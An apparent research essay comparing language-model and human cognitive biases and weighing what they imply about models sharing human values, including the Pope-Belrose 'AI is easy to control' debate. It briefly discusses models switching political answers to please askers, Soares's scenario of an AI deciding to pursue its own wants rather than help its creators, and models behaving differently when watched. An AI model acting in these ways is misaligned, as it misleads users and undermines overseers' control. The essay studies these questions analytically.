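Learning by prediction may not distinguish models from people. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* argues that people are also predictors, at the same level of description, because they predict what they will sense next. Pope likewise notes that the brain learns to predict what the eyes will see, yet people don't sit in dark rooms to make prediction easier. Pope later added that this slightly overstated the case, since people may come to dislike unpredictable surroundings. But if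 a training objective tells us so little about the resulting mind, Yudkowsky can't infer alien thinking from the difficulty of the task, and Pope can't infer human-like thinking from the fact that brains and models both learn by prediction.

The bias experiments give some evidence on the actor comparison. An actor who knows the right answer could give it on request, but the belief bias that Lampinen and colleagues measured on syllogisms survived clear instructions and solved examples, so it was apparently more than a role those models could drop. On easy size comparisons, however, a few solved examples took Chinchilla from strongly biased answers to nearly perfect ones. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that a single network may have learned to give either an intuitive or a logical answer depending on context. This pattern fits both a person who thinks harder after a warning and an actor who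 picks up a hint about the role.

Models and people generalise differently from the same examples of mistakes. Lampinen and colleagues note that showing people a wrong answer, marked as wrong, can help them learn, but doing the same with language models generally makes them perform worse. Presumably models infer from the examples that the task includes giving some wrong answers, while people understand why a teacher would show them a mistake.

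### Testing the argument against the four explanations

Lampinen and colleagues propose that content effects could arise because models copy people's mistakes or because they converge on a useful habit. The second explanation has a counterpart in psychology, where some researchers see human biases as sensible adaptations to limited time and memory.

Each step of the argument is affected differently depending on whether the resemblance comes from copying, convergence, post-training or artefacts of the questions. One step is the claim that nobody trained the models to show human patterns. If the models copied the patterns, the developers didn't intend to teach them, but training still rewarded the model whenever it correctly predicted a biased judgement. If the models converged on the patterns, the claim is true in a stronger sense, because the model would have developed the habit without any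 examples of it. If post-training is responsible, as Cheung and colleagues think it is for omission bias in chatbots, example answers or raters may have taught the habit directly. If the result is an artefact of the questions, there may be no general habit to explain.

Models show these patterns on new problems, which is evidence against memorised answers. They could still be copying, since any competent learner extends a pattern it has seen many times. The new problems in these studies also closely resemble old ones, with new subjects in familiar logical forms. On less familiar problems, the models' resemblance to humans is less reliable. Centaur, which had trained on ten million human choices, kept using an outdated rule on a card-sorting test for far longer than people do.

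The conclusion about human-like generalisation then has to account for biases that came out reversed, exaggerated or absent:

- *Reversed.* All seven of Kraishan's models shifted the opposite way from people on framing in management decisions. If the cause is overcorrection, from the many texts that warn against such errors, the result still goes against the argument unless human readers of those texts overcorrect too.
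- *Exaggerated.* The chatbots in the study by Cheung and colleagues favoured inaction more than Americans did. Some exaggeration could come from the tendency, also seen in the opinion polls, to turn a spread of opinion into one answer.
- *Absent.* Reasoning models barely responded to framing when they could calculate the better gamble. Convergence handles this well, because a shortcut stops paying once the learner can work out the answer. It need not be unlike people either. Formal education goes with better logical reasoning, as Lampinen and colleagues point out, though stronger reasoners may simply stay in education longer.

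Explanations that can fit biases in either direction and of any size are hard to test. The hypothesis that models generalise as humans do has the same problem if its defenders count shared biases as support and attribute missing ones to education. To make it testable, they would need to say in advance how a person with the same training would behave.

Cultural skew raises the question of which people a model resembles. A model that answers by default like people from rich Western countries could still generalise as humans do, because every human also comes from somewhere in particular. A model that resembles nobody is a greater problem. Khan and colleagues found models whose answers were much further from each country's than the countries' were from one another, and other researchers found models that changed political sides when told who was asking. People also adjust their answers to please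 a questioner, but they usually keep more of their own opinions than these models did.

The table shows which explanation fits each main result best, and how much that result supports the claim that models generalise as people do.

| Result | Explanation that fits best | Support for human-like generalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Belief bias in base models on new problems | Copying or convergence | Some if convergence, little if copying |
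| Human-like distortion of probabilities in a model trained only on arithmetic | Convergence | Some, but limited to numbers |
| Chatbots' preference for inaction | Post-training | Little |
| Framing effects on the 600-lives problem | Unclear, with familiarity as a likely part | Little |
| Western default answers | The mix of writers, strengthened by post-training | Very little |

The arithmetic model of Zhu and colleagues had read no sentences, so it fits poorly with an argument that depends on human data. If convergence is the main explanation, models resemble people where both face similar problems in a similar world, and human text is only one way of describing that world. Lampinen and colleagues add that language models do not experience the situations they read about, and that they receive language passively, whereas people use it to deal with one another. Convergence would be least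 likely for habits that people learn from living through situations and using language with others.

### How far a content effect should change our minds

Bayes' rule gives a way to put a number on this. Suppose there are only two possibilities. Either models generalise as humans do, or they merely predict text well. Suppose also, with numbers invented for illustration, that we start at 50% for each, that a model with human-like generalisation would show content effects with probability 0.9, and that a mere text predictor would show them with probability 0.8. The second figure is high because ordinary text contains both biased judgements and mostly believable statements. After we observe a content effect, the probability of human-like generalisation is

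(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 0.53.

We would expect much the same observation whether or not models generalise as humans do, so it changes our estimate by only three percentage points. The table adds other possible observations, again with invented probabilities and a starting estimate of 50% for each.

| Observation | Probability if models generalise as humans do | Probability if they merely predict text | Resulting probability of human-like generalisation |
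|---|---|---|---|
| Content effects on new problems | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.53 |
| No content effects | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.33 |
| Framing effects in the opposite direction to people's | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.25 |
| A human bias that the training text could not have taught | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.86 |

With these numbers, finding no content effects would have lowered our confidence in the hypothesis by 17 points, while finding them raises it by only three. The test that Lampinen and colleagues ran could therefore have counted against the hypothesis, but the result they got supports it only slightly.

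The invented figure of 0.8, the chance that a mere text predictor would show content effects, matters most. Someone who put that chance at 0.3 would end up at 0.75 instead of 0.53, but would have to explain why a model that reads so many believable statements, and so many bad arguments for them, would be unlikely to pick up the bias.

More studies of the same kind would not help much either. Each content effect multiplies the odds by 0.9 / 0.8 = 1.125, so reaching 90% would take 19 independent results. Results from models trained on much the same text are far from independent, so the nineteenth might add almost nothing.

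### Observations that would count for more

A good test would use a result that human-like generalisation predicts and text prediction does not. One candidate is a match with a human regularity that people don't write down. Lampinen and colleagues found that models were more confident on problems that people answered faster, although training text contains hardly any records of how long people took over syllogisms. They also cite research in which language models predicted nearly all the explainable variation in the brain's responses to sentences, although brain recordings are not part of the training text in any useful form.

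Both findings are better evidence than a shared error, though still limited. The link with response times is weak, and unusual phrasing in a problem might by itself slow people down and lower a model's confidence. Studies of brain responses usually fit a regression from the model's internal numbers to the recordings, so they show that those numbers contain useful information, as in the arithmetic experiment. These studies also concern language, and according to Lampinen and colleagues, neuroscientists generally place the control processes that override a first impression mainly in frontal regions outside the brain's language areas. A model could therefore match the language areas closely and still lack anything like this control.

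Researchers could also train a model only on text written before 1981, when Tversky and Kahneman published the 600-lives problem. If the model still showed the framing effect, we could rule out familiarity with that problem and later discussions of it as the cause. The model could still have copied the effect from older text, since people were swayed by wording long before anyone studied it. The experiment with invented worlds described earlier would go further, because researchers could remove all biased judgements from the text.

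Researchers usually test models for known human biases. Psychologists could also look for an unexplained quirk in several models, publish a prediction that people share it, and only then test people. The training data could not have included any account of the human result. If people did share the quirks, that would be surprising under most versions of mere text prediction, especially if finished writing rarely shows them. Much published text is the result of hours of editing, as Yudkowsky points out, so it hides many errors that people make under time pressure. The proportion of failed predictions would be just as informative, provided the researchers reported every prediction.

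The most direct test of generalisation would teach people and models the same new thing. For example, both could learn an invented category from six examples and then sort 50 new objects, some of them very different from the examples. Researchers would then check whether models and people draw the boundary in the same places, including where several boundaries would be equally reasonable. They would need people from several countries, since agreement among British online workers might not hold elsewhere. They would also need to give the models the task with and without a human character in the prompt. Boundaries similar to people's in both conditions would count against the idea that models resemble people only when playing a human character.

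Even this could not fully refute Yudkowsky's actor analogy. A sufficiently good predictor of people would match them on every test in which it was predicting people. The comparison is informative only if the model has a reason to do something other than predict people, such as a reward for accuracy, and still makes human errors that it is able to avoid. The steering experiments by Valentino and colleagues hint at such an ability, since a model's activations contained better information about validity than its answers did. It is unclear whether this resembles an actor holding back or a distracted student, because no one can run the same procedure on a student.

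### From shared errors to shared values

Even if these tests showed that models extend factual lessons as people do, the same claim about values would still need a separate argument. A syllogism tests what a model judges to follow from the premises, not what it would try to bring about.

Pope supports this step by arguing that developers can most easily give a model the tendencies that its training data demonstrate many times. Yudkowsky's example of a hard goal is making a copy of a strawberry that is identical down to the cells, without destroying the world. Pope answers that there are almost no examples of anyone pursuing that goal, but a great many of people acting on ordinary human values.

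Pope and Nora Belrose extended the case in the essay *AI is easy to control*, which Samin (2023) quotes and criticises in *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"*. They argue that values must be fairly simple because nearly everyone in a society shares them and children learn them within a few years, while science can be more complex because specialists divide it up. They also expect an AI that learns morality early to want to stay moral as it becomes more powerful.

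Their critics accept that a capable AI will understand human values. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objects in *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"* (2023) that working out what people want is different from caring about it, and Samin makes the same objection. Pope replied to Soares that the original essay had instead argued that human values are easy for a model to learn and to connect to its decisions, so a model would become aligned before it became capable enough to destroy civilisation.

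This reply identifies the disagreement precisely, but the bias experiments provide little evidence on it, because they show at most that models pick up human judgements from text. The disagreement is over whether those judgements would govern a model's decisions when it has goals to pursue.

Soares also describes how an AI could think like a human without having human-like motives. Imagine an AI trained on records of the mathematician John von Neumann's thoughts until it reasons as he did in many situations. It might then reason, as von Neumann might have in its place, that it is not human, that strange beings are trying to use it, and that it should work out what it really wants before helping them. It would be reasoning as von Neumann did, but its conclusion would depend on motives that the training need not have copied. This thought experiment doesn't show that such an outcome is likely,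 but it does show why even very good evidence of human-like reasoning would leave the question of motives open.

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI designed to work like a brain, argues in *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose* (2023) that children become kind adults mainly because evolution gave them drives such as compassion and a wish to fit in, and that people don't learn their values from text or upbringing alone. A model trained on raters' preferences learns something about adults' tastes, which differ from the drives that produced them. An adult's sense of humour, for example, is very different from whatever innate signals make a baby laugh. If Byrnes is right, a model could learn from human data as efficiently as a child and still not acquire values as a child does, because it starts without these drives.

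Byrnes also argues that people and models imitate by different means. A pretrained model outputs what it expects to see next. A person can also predict the next word, but saying it is a separate action, and people copy others only when they want to. Expecting and wanting may be less distinct than this suggests, since people often come to believe what they want to be true. But the argument is a reason to doubt that shared errors come from a shared way of learning, and the doubt is greater for values, because they concern what people want.

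Despite criticising Pope and Belrose's essay, Byrnes finds many of its optimistic claims plausible for future AI trained much as current language models are, along with many pessimistic ones. Byrnes claims more firmly that the essay wouldn't apply to systems trained in a substantially different way. The argument from shared biases has the same limit, because it depends on human text being the main source of a model's habits. A comment under Yudkowsky's post had already noted that developers were adding synthetic data and other training methods to text prediction. The larger the share of training these additions make up, the less we can infer about the finished system from a human-like habit in a base model.

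Testing for shared values would require a different kind of experiment, in which models and people face the same choices with consequences inside a task, such as whether to break a promise to a user to finish sooner. Questionnaires and dilemmas are a poor substitute because models' moral verdicts can change when a researcher relabels the options. The situations should also differ from those in post-training, since a model that behaves well only where raters have already corrected it hasn't shown how it generalises.

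Researchers could also check whether a model's grasp of what people value affects what it does. Borrowing a method from the experiments on truth and validity, they could steer a model along the direction that separates actions people approve of from actions they condemn, and see whether its decisions change as well as its moral judgements. If only the judgements changed, that would support Soares and Samin. If the decisions also changed, whether or not the prompt suggested that someone was watching, that would support Pope. Repeating the measurement on copies saved throughout training would test Pope's claim that values come to guide decisions before a model acquires dangerous abilities.

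Passing all of these tests would show that a model learns values somewhat as people do, but many readers of the argument may want more than that. Belrose and Pope call human upbringing unreliable, because plenty of people are selfish when they can get away with it. A model with human-like values might be selfish in the same way.
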